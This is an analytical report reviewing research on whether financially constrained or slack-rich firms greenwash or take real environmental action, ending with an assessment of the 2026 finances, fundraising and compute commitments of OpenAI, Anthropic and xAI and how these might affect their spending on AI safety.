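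The two explanations predict different effects of scrutiny. If firms understate mainly to avoid critics, closer scrutiny should make them understate more, much as it leads some firms to disclose nothing in Lyon and Maxwell's audit model. In Kim and Lyon's data, scrutiny weakened the link between low profits and understatement in deregulated states. This favours their explanation, at least for the utilities, although only one of their three measures of scrutiny gave a result significant at the 5% level.

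### Falling short of a target

Firms may also take risks because they are missing a target, even if they have plenty of money. This idea comes from Cyert and March's 1963 behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge profits against an aspiration level, the performance they treat as satisfactory. They base this level on the firm's own past or on the results of similar firms. When profits fall below it, they search for a remedy and become more willing to accept a risky one.

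Suppose a chemical company wants to make £10 million this year and is on course for £9.5 million. It could save £0.6 million by not treating its waste, but would then face a 20% chance of a £5 million fine. Although the expected fine of £1 million is more than the saving, skipping treatment gives the company an 80% chance of reaching its target, and it may have no safer way to do so. A company on course for £10.5 million would reach the target anyway, so it has no reason to take the risk. This difference in incentives can arise even if neither company is short of cash.

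In *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues tested the theory on private manufacturers in the United Kingdom. They found 187 cases in which a manufacturer had broken environmental or safety law between 2008 and 2012, and matched the manufacturer in each case with one in the same industry that had similar sales but no such violation. They measured profits as return on assets and compared them with two aspiration levels: the firm's own average over the previous two years and the average for its industry.

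These two comparisons can give different results. A firm whose return was 6% and then 8% has an aspiration level of 7% based on its own past. If its return falls to 5% while the industry average is 4%, it is failing relative to its own past but succeeding relative to its industry. About a third of the offenders had mixed results like this.

Wiengarten and colleagues found that offences became more likely as profits fell further below either aspiration level, and also as profits rose further above it. The example of the chemical company would not suggest the second finding. Managers of very successful firms may think they will not get caught, or may fear they cannot keep up their results legally. Wiengarten and colleagues favour overconfidence as the general explanation, but suggest that fear of missing a goal fits Volkswagen. The carmaker was growing and highly profitable when it installed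 devices that cheated American emissions tests. It wanted to become the largest carmaker in the world, and needed to sell "clean" diesel cars in the United States to do so.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Of the 187 offenders, 84 earned less than their industry average, compared with 81 of the 187 law-abiding firms. Offences had almost no correlation with how far profits were above or below either level. The pattern appears only after adjusting for size, wages, other characteristics and the matching of the firms. It also appeared with a different statistical method, but among firms with several sites it held only for profits above the aspiration level.

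The study also provides little evidence about greenwashing, because 157 of the offenders had broken safety law and only 33 had broken environmental law. False accounting is a closer parallel because it also misleads outsiders. Wiengarten and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Harris and Bromiley in which firms were more likely to misstate their accounts when they performed below their aspirations.

Kim and Lyon's tests with relative profits come close to testing the theory on environmental claims, since other utilities' profits are a natural aspiration level, but the theory is so flexible that the results hardly test it. Utilities that earned less than their peers overstated more under regulation and understated more under competition. The theory fits both results because it predicts that a struggling firm will look for a remedy, but not which one it will find. A better environmental image might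 help a utility where officials decide how much it can earn, while hiding green spending might help where shareholders resent it.

Research on whether low profits reduce environmental action may reach opposite answers depending on which aspiration level it uses, the performance of a firm's peers or the firm's own past performance. Saridakis, Angelidou and Woodside (2023), in *How Historical and Social Aspirations Reshape the Relationship between Corporate Financial Performance*, studied the social and environmental activities of 405 American firms. Firms that did better than their peers engaged in more of these activities, while firms that did better than their own past engaged in fewer. They propose that this is because managers know why their own results changed but can only guess why other firms' results differ.

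### Earnings pressure and greenwashing scores

Studies that use the disclosure-minus-performance score tend to link low profits with exaggeration. Li and colleagues found wider gaps between disclosure and performance at less profitable Chinese firms. *How Does Social Trust Shape Corporate Greenwashing in a Weak Institution?* examined 13,465 yearly observations of Chinese listed firms from 2009 to 2022. It found wider gaps in provinces where people trusted one another more, perhaps because fewer people checked firms' claims, and this link was stronger at firms with lower profits or more competitors.

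As in Li and colleagues' study, weak finances only strengthen the effect of another cause of greenwashing. But the results offer some support for Kim and Lyon's view that firms gain from impressing officials. Firms that greenwashed in high-trust provinces were more likely to receive environmental subsidies and to avoid environmental penalties, although their environmental performance did not improve.

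Qiu (2026), in *Two Essays on Corporate Greenwashing and Financial Reporting Quality*, looked for signs of earnings pressure in the accounts of American listed firms from 2003 to 2024. Managers have some freedom over when they record income and costs, which they can use to raise the current year's reported profit when they need to hit a target. Qiu found that firms with higher greenwashing scores used this kind of adjustment more.

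This would fit a firm that exaggerates both its profits and its emissions performance to investors because it is missing its targets, though Qiu did not measure whether the firms were missing theirs. Qiu also found that firms with higher greenwashing scores were quicker to record losses than gains. This caution usually restrains managers from inflating profits, so the two findings are hard to explain together as the result of pressure on a firm.

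### Green talk before weak results

American companies that talk more about the environment tend to report weaker results afterwards. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025), a working paper on 4,457 listed firms, analysed quarterly earnings calls from 2008 to 2023. It measured the share of each management presentation made up of sentences about climate change, natural resources, pollution or ecosystems. It left out the question sessions that followed, since analysts choose those topics.

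| Period after the year before the calls | Earnings growth | Sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −5.6 points | −0.6 points |
| 2 years | −10.6 points | −1.5 points |
| 3 years | −10.7 points | −2.2 points |

The table shows the percentage-point change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in environmental talk, compared with firms in the same industry and year and adjusted for size, profitability and debt. Earnings growth varies so much that a change of 10.6 points is less than 3% of a standard deviation, so environmental talk is a very poor guide to how any single company will do.

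Firms that talked more about the environment also earned slightly less than analysts had forecast before the calls. Managers usually know more than analysts about the coming year, so they may have talked about it more when they expected little good financial news.

*Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* explains the pattern with a model in which claims cost nothing to make and nobody can check them. Suppose a fifth of investors would pay an extra $5 a share for a sustainable firm, so that a believable claim adds $1 to a firm's share price. Suppose also that the firm's cash flow is equally likely to be $5 a share above or below the average, and that only the firm knows which. If a claim added $1 to the share price with no offsetting loss, every firm would make it and investors would stop believing it.

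The claim can stay believable if firms with poor prospects make it more often. Suppose they make it 55% of the time and firms with good prospects 45% of the time. Investors then expect cash flow to be $0.50 below average when they hear the claim and $0.50 above average when they don't. Making the claim therefore lowers the cash flow investors expect by $1 but earns the firm $1 from sustainable investors, so firms have no reason to make it every time.

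In this model, firms with poor prospects make the claim at a lower level of real sustainability than firms with good prospects. Weak finances therefore go with weaker grounds for green claims, even though no firm is financially constrained. However, each firm does equally well whether it makes the claim or stays silent, so it has no incentive to follow the pattern that makes the claims believable.

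The model also predicts that firms will talk more when investors are less certain about their cash flow, because less bad news in a claim is then enough to cancel the same premium. If cash flow could be $10 above or below average, a gap of 5 percentage points between the two kinds of firm would be enough, instead of 10. In the data, firms whose analysts disagreed most about future earnings talked more than firms whose analysts disagreed least, by 8.5% of a standard deviation. Smaller disappointments, relative to that uncertainty, also followed their talk.

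A simpler explanation is that some firms spend heavily on environmental projects, describe them truthfully, and earn less for a few years because of the cost. The study measures how much firms talk, not whether they exaggerate, so it cannot rule this out.

These findings seem to conflict with Kim and Lyon's finding that low profits led utilities with demanding shareholders to say less about their emissions cuts. Managers in both cases were probably thinking of investors, so the contrast is not simply between regulators and investors, but the investors may have differed. Kim and Lyon assume that shareholders see green spending as a waste of their money, which was probably true of most utility shareholders around 2000. The earnings-call model applies only if at least some investors will pay extra for a sustainable firm, and such investors were more common by the 2010s.

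The two studies also differ in that Kim and Lyon compared claims with current profits, while the earnings-call study compared talk with later results. A firm can spend ten minutes of a presentation on the environment and still understate how much it has cut its emissions. A direct test would compare low-profit firms' claims with certified records of their emissions in the same year, and group the firms by who owns their shares. If the audience determines whether a firm overstates or understates its cuts, firms with many sustainable investors should overstate them and firms with few should understate them.

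## Does spare money lead to real action?

Firms with spare cash tend to have better environmental performance, but those with surplus staff and overhead do not, and in one large American study their performance was worse. This complicates the slack-resources claim that firms do good when they can afford to.

The slack-resources claim is that managers with a surplus try things they would otherwise not consider. This goes further than the argument that a shortage of money reduces environmental action. A firm may be able to fund every project it considers worthwhile and have nothing left over. In Hong and colleagues' model, more cash would not change such a firm's spending on responsibility, but under the slack-resources claim it would.

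### What a surplus can buy

*Organizational slack and corporate greening* (Bowen, 2002) describes two opposite uses of slack. A firm can use it to experiment with environmental innovations or green products. It can also build buffers, such as a large environmental department or a lobbying operation, which absorb outside pressure so the core business does not have to change. After 35 interviews in British public companies, Bowen concluded that the effects of slack on decisions are complex and often contradictory.

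A paint manufacturer with £5 million to spare could test a water-based paint that releases less solvent into the air. It could instead spend the money on staff to answer campaigners, write sustainability reports and argue against stricter solvent limits, without changing what the factory produces.

Lobbying is an exception to the premise that symbolic action costs little, because a firm that is short of money cannot afford a lobbying operation. Financial slack could therefore pay for symbolic action as easily as for substantive action.

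### Spare cash and surplus overhead

Many studies of slack, or spare money, don't measure it. *Slack-resources hypothesis*, for example, followed 624 listed American companies from 2001 to 2007 and found that better financial performance led to better social performance. But it measured financial performance by market value added, roughly how much more a firm is worth than investors have put into it. A solar installer that spends every dollar on panels and wages could do well on this measure with no slack. The study also found that firms directed resources to particular areas, such as employees or the environment, rather than to social responsibility as a whole, so a firm with spare money may spend none of it on reducing pollution.

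Symeou, Zyglidopoulos and Gardberg (2019), in *Corporate environmental performance*, criticise the use of profit as a stand-in for slack, and measure unabsorbed and absorbed slack separately. They studied 753 American public firms from 1991 to 2008, using environmental data from the Toxics Release Inventory, as Xu and Kim did. Environmental performance was better at firms with more unabsorbed slack and worse at those with more absorbed slack, and both relationships were statistically significant.

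Symeou and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily managers can redirect each resource. Cash is uncommitted, so a manager can put it into a search for cleaner technology. Excess staff and overhead are part of daily operations, so they are hard to identify and even harder to redeploy.

That explains why absorbed slack wouldn't help, but not why it would do harm. One possible reason is general inefficiency, since a factory that wastes labour may also waste chemicals. Another is Bowen's buffers, because a large environmental department is a form of absorbed slack.

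The relationships also varied with circumstances:

| | Link between unabsorbed slack and good performance | Link between absorbed slack and poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Industry leaves managers more discretion | Stronger | Weaker |
| Firm has higher environmental aspirations | Stronger | Weaker |
| Firm is under more regulatory pressure | Stronger | Stronger |

The last row fits the idea of buffers. A firm with spare cash can buy equipment when regulators press it, while a firm with a large bureaucracy may use that bureaucracy to resist. However, regulators pay more attention to firms that pollute heavily, so poor environmental performance may partly cause the pressure.

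*How does top management's environmental awareness influence green innovation* (2025) found a similar contrast among Chinese manufacturers. Firms whose managers were more aware of environmental issues produced more green innovation. Unabsorbed slack strengthened this link, and absorbed slack weakened it.

### Whether a firm can have too much slack

Heubeck and Ahrens (2024), in *Governing the Responsible Investment of Slack Resources in Environmental, Social, and Governance*, found that slack helps only up to a point. They studied 165 companies that belonged to the Nasdaq-100, an index of large nonfinancial firms, between 2010 and 2021. They compared each firm's slack with its ESG score from the data company LSEG a year later, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their measure of slack is

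½ × [overhead / sales + ½ × (current assets / current liabilities + equity / liabilities)].

The overhead term represents absorbed slack, and the two ratios in the inner bracket represent unabsorbed slack. Overhead contributed only about 0.1 of the average firm's score of 1.0, so the score mostly reflects liquid assets and low debt.

In Heubeck and Ahrens's straight-line model, each additional unit of slack was associated with an ESG score 1.9 points higher, a result just short of significance at the 5% level. A curve fitted the data better and implies the following scores, relative to a firm with no slack.

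| Slack | ESG score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (average) | +4.8 |
| 2.0 | +7.6 |
| 2.9 (turning point) | +8.4 |
| 4.0 | +7.1 |
| 5.0 | +3.7 |

The environmental part of the score followed a similar curve, while slack had no significant relationship with the governance part.

The downward half of the curve is doubtful. To reach the turning point, a firm whose overhead is 20% of its sales would need, for example, current assets of about six times its short-term debts and equity of about five times its liabilities. Most of the firms had far less slack. Heubeck and Ahrens report a 95% confidence interval for the turning point of 0.025 to 5.640, but they report the same interval for other outcomes and smaller samples, so it is probably just the range of slack in their data. A benefit that levels off, as Hong and colleagues' model predicts, could also produce a curve like this, because a formula with a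 squared term that rises and flattens must eventually turn down.

When the two types of slack were tested separately, unabsorbed slack was positively related to ESG scores, but the result again just missed significance at the 5% level. The estimate for absorbed slack was also positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.20). This differs from the harm that Symeou and colleagues found, perhaps because overhead includes spending on training and staff, which may raise ESG scores without reducing toxic releases. The overhead ratio also rises when sales fall, so a firm in trouble can appear to have a surplus.

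The share of firms in the study with a board committee for corporate social responsibility rose from 39% in 2010 to 87% in 2021. Firms with a committee scored about 7.5 points higher. But an extra unit of slack was associated with only 0.3 more points at these firms, compared with 2.5 at firms without one. Heubeck and Ahrens suggest that the committees may lack the authority to direct spare money, or may concentrate on preventing misconduct. However, this difference in the effect of slack disappeared when they allowed the relationship between slack and the score to be curved.

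### Good causes and other people's money

If spare money does lead to good works, the reason may be that managers like good works and owners aren't watching closely. Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that a firm's managers and owners have different interests. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2013) tested whether this problem explains the last dollar firms spend on social responsibility.

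In their model, a manager divides the firm's cash between productive investment, dividends and a good cause that gives him private satisfaction but earns the owners nothing. If he owns a share α of the firm and pays tax on dividends at a rate τ, he keeps

α × (1 − τ)

of each dollar the firm pays out. The smaller this figure is, the less the good cause costs him personally.

In 2003 the United States cut its top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%, which let every manager who owned shares keep more of each dollar paid out. Suppose that, before the cut, spending $10,000 on a good cause gave a firm's executives satisfaction worth $3.90. If they owned 0.3% of the firm, a project that earned 20% on the same $10,000 would also be worth $3.90 to them after tax at 35% (0.003 × 0.65 × $2,000). They would therefore prefer the good cause to any project that earned less than 20%, even one that beat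 the 5% investors could earn elsewhere. The next table repeats the calculation for the typical stake in each third of the firms studied.

| Executives' stake | Return a project needs to beat the good cause, before the tax cut | After the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 46% |
| 0.3% | 20% | 15% |
| 2.1% | Any worthwhile project beats it | Any worthwhile project beats it |

Few projects earn between 46% and 60%, so executives with tiny stakes would hardly change what they do. Executives with large stakes were already spending nothing on good works, so they have nothing to cut. The tax cut should therefore reduce good works most at firms where executives own a moderate share.

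Cheng and colleagues tested this on 503 firms from the S&P 500, using KLD's responsibility ratings. The average score fell from 0.66 in the four years before the tax cut to 0.33 in the four years that began with it. By the end of 2004, scores at firms with moderate ownership had fallen 0.49 points more than at firms with high ownership (22% of a standard deviation) and 0.32 points more than at firms with low ownership (14%). The comparison with low-ownership firms was significant only at the 10% level, and by 2006 it was no longer significant.

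A general trend does not easily explain the pattern, because it would have to begin in 2003 and affect the middle group most. Cheng and colleagues also found no such pattern when they repeated the test as if the tax cut had happened in earlier years. Ma points out in *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment* that the tax cut also exposed managers to more of their firm's risk, which made them more cautious about innovation. They might therefore have dropped some responsible projects that were risky. But the extra risk was greatest for managers with large stakes, and their firms did not cut the most.

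Close shareholder votes provided a separate test. Shareholders of American firms often propose changes that would make managers more accountable, such as removing defences against takeovers. Proposals that get 51% of the vote are much like those that get 49%, except that boards are under strong pressure to adopt the ones that pass. Firms' KLD scores grew by about 0.6 points less after a proposal narrowly passed than after one narrowly failed, compared with a standard deviation of 1.6 for annual changes. This estimate excludes proposals to limit executives' pay. Those seemed to have the opposite effect, perhaps because managers made up for lost pay with more good works, but that result was not statistically significant.

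The size of these effects is uncertain. Only 157 of the 3,853 votes in the main test were within one percentage point of the threshold, and most close votes took place between 2008 and 2011, when shareholders were unusually combative. In a 2012 account of the same project, Cheng, Hong and Shue estimated the effect of a close vote at about 2 points. They also predicted and reported that firms with low ownership would cut their good works more than firms with high ownership, without singling out a middle group. Because the prediction changed between drafts, it is a weaker test than one fixed in advance, although the vote results have the same direction in both versions.

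This research also conflicts with how Heubeck and Ahrens interpret their curve. They attribute lower ESG scores at very high levels of slack to complacent, unsupervised managers. In Cheng and colleagues' model, weakly supervised managers spend too much on good works. Agency theory can explain either result, depending on what one assumes managers want. Cheng and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it comes from events that changed managers' incentives, whereas the shape of a curve reveals little about motives.

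### Action that does not serve owners

Environmental spending can be substantive even if shareholders would have voted against it. A scrubber removes the same amount of pollution whether the manager bought it to avoid a fine, to please his neighbours or to win an award. Xu and Kim estimate that a dollar of abatement brings $60 of public benefit. The estimate is uncertain, but it shows how abatement could benefit the public even when it is a poor investment for shareholders.

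In the version of their paper published in 2023, Cheng, Hong and Shue report that the firms with moderate ownership also rose in value relative to others after the tax cut. This supports the view that the spending these firms gave up had not been serving shareholders. It does not show that the spending was wasted, because a share price leaves out most of the harm pollution does to other people. Shareholders could in theory use their gains to make up for the lost good works, but according to the Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight*, the paper shows that this was unlikely.

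A manager who wants recognition has more reason to fund a visible project, such as a nature reserve bearing the firm's name, than to replace a leaking valve. KLD's ratings are too broad to show which kind of project firms cut. The study therefore shows that some responsible activity depended on weak supervision, but it does not show that pollution control did.

Motive also affects how long the action lasts. Cheng and colleagues report that Apple's KLD score fell from between 4 and 6 in the early 1990s to 1 in 1996. They link this to the return of Steve Jobs, who ended the company's social responsibility programmes when it was close to bankruptcy. A shortage of money could explain the cuts, but the score remained well below its old level for most of the following years, even as Apple became extremely rich.

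### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Apple's case suggests that spare money is not enough to make a firm do good, and the results for absorbed slack suggest the same about environmental action. A firm can also act without spare money. An efficient motor can pay for itself, and a firm with no surplus can borrow to buy a filter, as the companies in Goetz's study did when long-term debt became cheaper. Regulation can also make a firm protect the environment before it spends on anything else, as Xu and Kim's results for closely monitored plants suggest.

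Financial slack seems to matter more when someone is pressing the firm to act. In *Corporate environmental, social, and governance greenwashing behavior under Central Environmental Protection Inspection*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied China's central government inspections using 2013–2022 data on companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The inspections reduced greenwashing a year later, and did so more at firms with more slack. Firms with powerful chief executives made more use of their slack to meet the government's demands.

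This is some of the most direct evidence on slack and greenwashing. But Lv and colleagues measured greenwashing by the gap between disclosure and performance, which a firm can narrow by cleaning up or by disclosing less. Only cleaning up requires much money, so the larger effect at firms with slack is a reason to think some of them cleaned up. The study adjusted for year and industry but not for lasting differences between firms, so well-run firms may have had more cash and also responded better to inspectors.

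## Are AI developers short of money in the relevant sense?

At the end of 2026, none of the leading AI developers looks clearly financially constrained. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still makes large losses but has raised money without giving up much of the company. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, makes an operating profit and in November completed the largest stock market listing on record. xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose AI business has also become profitable. But all three are growing very fast, and OpenAI's plans depend on money it has not yet raised.

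### Losses, profits and cash

These are the results for the third quarter of 2026. The three profit figures use different definitions, so they are only roughly comparable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX's AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | About $17 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Growth | 50% in three months | 45% in three months | Ninefold in a year |
| Profit or loss | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating) | About +$1.8 billion (adjusted operating) | +$0.4 billion (net) |

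OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from press reports, not published accounts. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. This leaves out $2.6 billion that it paid staff in shares. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so the loss fell from about 150% of revenue to about 110%.

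Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. The figures come from the S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. But $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge, mainly on notes that investors could convert into shares. When Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase in the notes' value as a loss. A researcher who used net income to find firms in financial trouble would therefore have ranked Anthropic near the top because its value had risen.

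However, Anthropic earned $974 million of operating income in the second quarter, its first operating profit in the six quarters that the filing covers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's first-half cash flow at +$3.9 billion and its third-quarter adjusted operating margin at 11%.

SpaceX's AI unit earned $431 million in the third quarter after losing $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* (2026). These earnings are a poor measure of demand for Grok because the unit includes the social network X and, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, makes its money mainly by renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google.

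The unit also uses far more cash than its profit figure shows. Its capital spending was $16.4 billion in the quarter, more than twice its revenue. SpaceX as a whole spent $19.6 billion on capital projects and had adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $8.8 billion, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. SpaceX therefore had to draw at least $10.8 billion from its reserves or outside funding.

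Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, but they also want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion in its largest ever share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Specialist AI developers and established technology companies therefore both seek outside capital, but Google and Meta would still have large profitable businesses if investors refused.

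### What it costs to raise more

OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a company presentation that the Financial Times saw. It expects revenue of $840 billion over the five years, and plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). In May it had forecast a shortfall of $305 billion. OpenAI declined to comment on the figures (The Straits Times, *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030*, 2026; the title is in Singapore dollars).

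According to reports in September based on unnamed sources, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that raises $30 billion by selling about 2% of its equity does not look short of money. Raising the whole $280 billion at the same valuation would mean selling about 20%.

OpenAI doesn't need to raise the whole amount, because it already raised $122 billion in March. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says this money should last until 2028. If all of it goes toward the shortfall, OpenAI still has to raise about $156 billion. The next table shows how much of the company it would have to sell, counting the new money as part of the valuation.

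| Amount raised | At $1.4 trillion | At $1.25 trillion | At $625 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| $156 billion | 11.1% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| $280 billion | 20.0% | 22.4% | 44.8% |

For comparison, the March round was worth about 14% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. OpenAI could therefore fund the rest of its plan by selling a smaller share than it sold in March, if its valuation holds and its forecasts are right. Revenue has to grow almost tenfold by 2030. If total revenue were 20% below forecast and OpenAI didn't cut spending, the shortfall would grow by $168 billion.

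These percentages show the average price of the money. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist define constraint by how steeply that price rises when a firm asks for more, and on that measure the evidence from the autumn is less favourable to OpenAI. The company cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Interfax-Ukraine later reported a round of $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, citing CNBC's unnamed sources. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the first instalment.

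If these reports are right, OpenAI raised half as much as it first wanted, at a valuation 11% lower. Even at the lower valuation, raising the full $30 billion would have meant selling only 2.4% of the company. It would be odd for a company with a $278 billion shortfall to turn that down, so perhaps investors did not offer it. But OpenAI had enough cash to last until 2028 and may have preferred to wait for a better price, which constrained firms usually can't do. The episode is therefore compatible with either a mild financial constraint or a choice to wait.

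Anthropic's listing is much easier to interpret. It priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range, and orders came to nearly seven times the shares available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The Nasdaq 100 fell 4.4% that week. Anthropic itself received $79.4 billion, about 5% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. The shares opened at $111.50, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). At that price, the shares Anthropic sold would have raised another $27 billion.

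Anthropic didn't urgently need the money from its listing either. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. Yet it is only five years old and pays no dividend, both of which the usual indices treat as signs of financial constraint.

The main threat to this comfortable position is what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing. Estimates of the total differ, possibly because some contracts set only a minimum or a maximum. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion over a decade, and Mowshowitz estimates about $800 billion. 24 часа's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026) gives Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion, about 80% of it under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel or that require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity.

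Based on the Reuters figure, the fixed part is roughly $41 billion a year if spread evenly, compared with revenue of about $67 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can afford this now. If its revenue fell by half, it would have to draw on its reserves, and a company doing that can go from financial slack to distress without a long period of constraint in between. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it may need more financing "sooner than expected".

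SpaceX has also raised money easily, with about $86 billion from its own listing in June. But its AI unit, xAI, is unusually exposed to a competitor, Anthropic, and might run short of money if Anthropic did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes contracts under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than xAI's total revenue in the third quarter.

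### How selling shares can shape conduct

A company can raise money easily and still care a great deal about what investors think when it does. Suppose a developer delays a model for three months of safety testing, and its valuation falls by 5% until the model comes out. If the developer sells no shares during the delay, its owners lose nothing once the price recovers. If it sells $15 billion of shares during the delay, it has to give up about $0.8 billion more of the company to raise the same sum. For a sale the size of Anthropic's, the cost would be about $4.2 billion.

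This is the same incentive as in Lyon and Maxwell's model, where a firm about to sell shares gives more weight to its current share price. The incentive grows with the size of the sale, not with how badly the firm needs the money, so in November 2026 it was probably stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Paying staff in shares has a similar effect, because when the share price is lower, a developer has to give staff more shares to keep them.

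OpenAI's incentive is smaller at any one moment but lasts longer. It must keep investors' confidence for years to carry out its plan, as Reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026) points out. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle have also based revenue expectations on their contracts with OpenAI, so a loss of confidence would spread well beyond OpenAI's shareholders.

Investors' preferences are less clear. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had made the right decision. Investors who fear an accident or a lawsuit might instead pay more for a cautious company. As with the utilities that Kim and Lyon studied, the pressure could push a company's claims in either direction, depending on its audience.

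Anthropic has some protection against impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily remove managers who spend heavily on safety, although they can still sell their shares and make the next fundraising more expensive.

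The risks that Anthropic describes to investors mostly concern a shortage of time. It warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic quotes a passage saying that Anthropic might also have to withdraw or retrain a model already in use "at significant expense". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic understated its commitment to safety in order to attract investors, which would be closer to brownwashing than to greenwashing.

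OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 shows how hard it is to separate financial from safety motives. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited concern about AI safety. Some experts quoted by Tom's Hardware suspect that OpenAI was also worried about how the stock market would value a company with such large losses. Both explanations fit the delay, and investors had no direct way to check Altman's.

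### Whether computing power is scarcer than money

A developer with plenty of cash could still neglect safety research if it cannot get enough computing power. Testing a model, or studying how it works internally, uses the same chips as training new models and serving customers.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $20,000 each a year, uses all of them, and cannot get more until next year. Each chip that serves customers brings in $50,000 a year. If the safety team gets 5,000 chips, the accounts will show a cost of $100 million, but the developer gives up $250 million of revenue. Raising another $10 billion from investors would not change this. The chips have a shadow cost, as money does in Whited and Wu's model.

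The developer may also be tempted to postpone the research until more chips arrive. A paper mill that builds its treatment plant a year late still gets a working plant, but if a safety team tests a model a year late, customers may have been using it for most of that time.

Some evidence suggests that computing power is hard to get. Mowshowitz says Anthropic will need more than the roughly $800 billion of computing it has committed to buy. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic depends on a small number of suppliers and expects computing to remain its largest operating expense. Anthropic rents capacity from the owner of a direct competitor, which a company with better options might avoid. New capacity also takes time to arrive. Some of the SpaceX contracts date from May, but Anthropic did not expect all the capacity until December.

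The same contracts support the opposite view. SpaceX rents data centres to several competitors at once, so a developer with enough money can buy computing even from a rival. SpaceX's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in a year, according to Gulf News. Many investors worry that the industry is building too much, and a company that must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it could end up with unused chips. Using them for safety research would then cost Anthropic almost nothing extra.

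None of this shows that safety researchers lack resources. OpenAI's forecast, as Tom's Hardware reports it, does not separate computing for safety research from the rest of the $856 billion. Anthropic's warnings about speed suggest that time may be another bottleneck. If models arrive too fast to evaluate, researchers might benefit more from extra time than from extra chips.

### Which mechanism fits each company

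OpenAI most resembles a fast-growing company with low profits. It is like the hypothetical drug developer that loses money every year but raises more with little trouble, except that in November OpenAI had to settle for less than it wanted. It would come closer to being truly short of money if investors lost confidence before the money it raised in March runs out in 2028. The argument that companies short of money replace action with talk is therefore mainly a prediction about what OpenAI might do in that case.

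Anthropic is growing and has more unabsorbed slack than almost any company of its age. Research on environmental conduct gives some reason to expect substantive action from such a firm, especially under outside pressure. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that Amodei made a version of the slack argument on the day of the listing, when he said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve "to do the right thing". He was speaking to new shareholders, so the remark is weak evidence of what Anthropic will spend. The growth mechanism may also work against substantive action. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

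xAI is a growing division of a larger company, and its access to money depends on what SpaceX decides to give it. Its profit is small, at about 6% of revenue, and comes mostly from renting out computers. If SpaceX had to save cash, it might cut safety work at xAI even though SpaceX itself could still borrow, much as the companies that Xu and Kim studied moved money between plants.

Google and Meta come closest to having slack, as the earlier studies use the term, because they have profits from other businesses that they could spend on safety without asking investors for money. Their plans to raise $80 billion and up to $95 billion suggest that AI expansion is using up that surplus.

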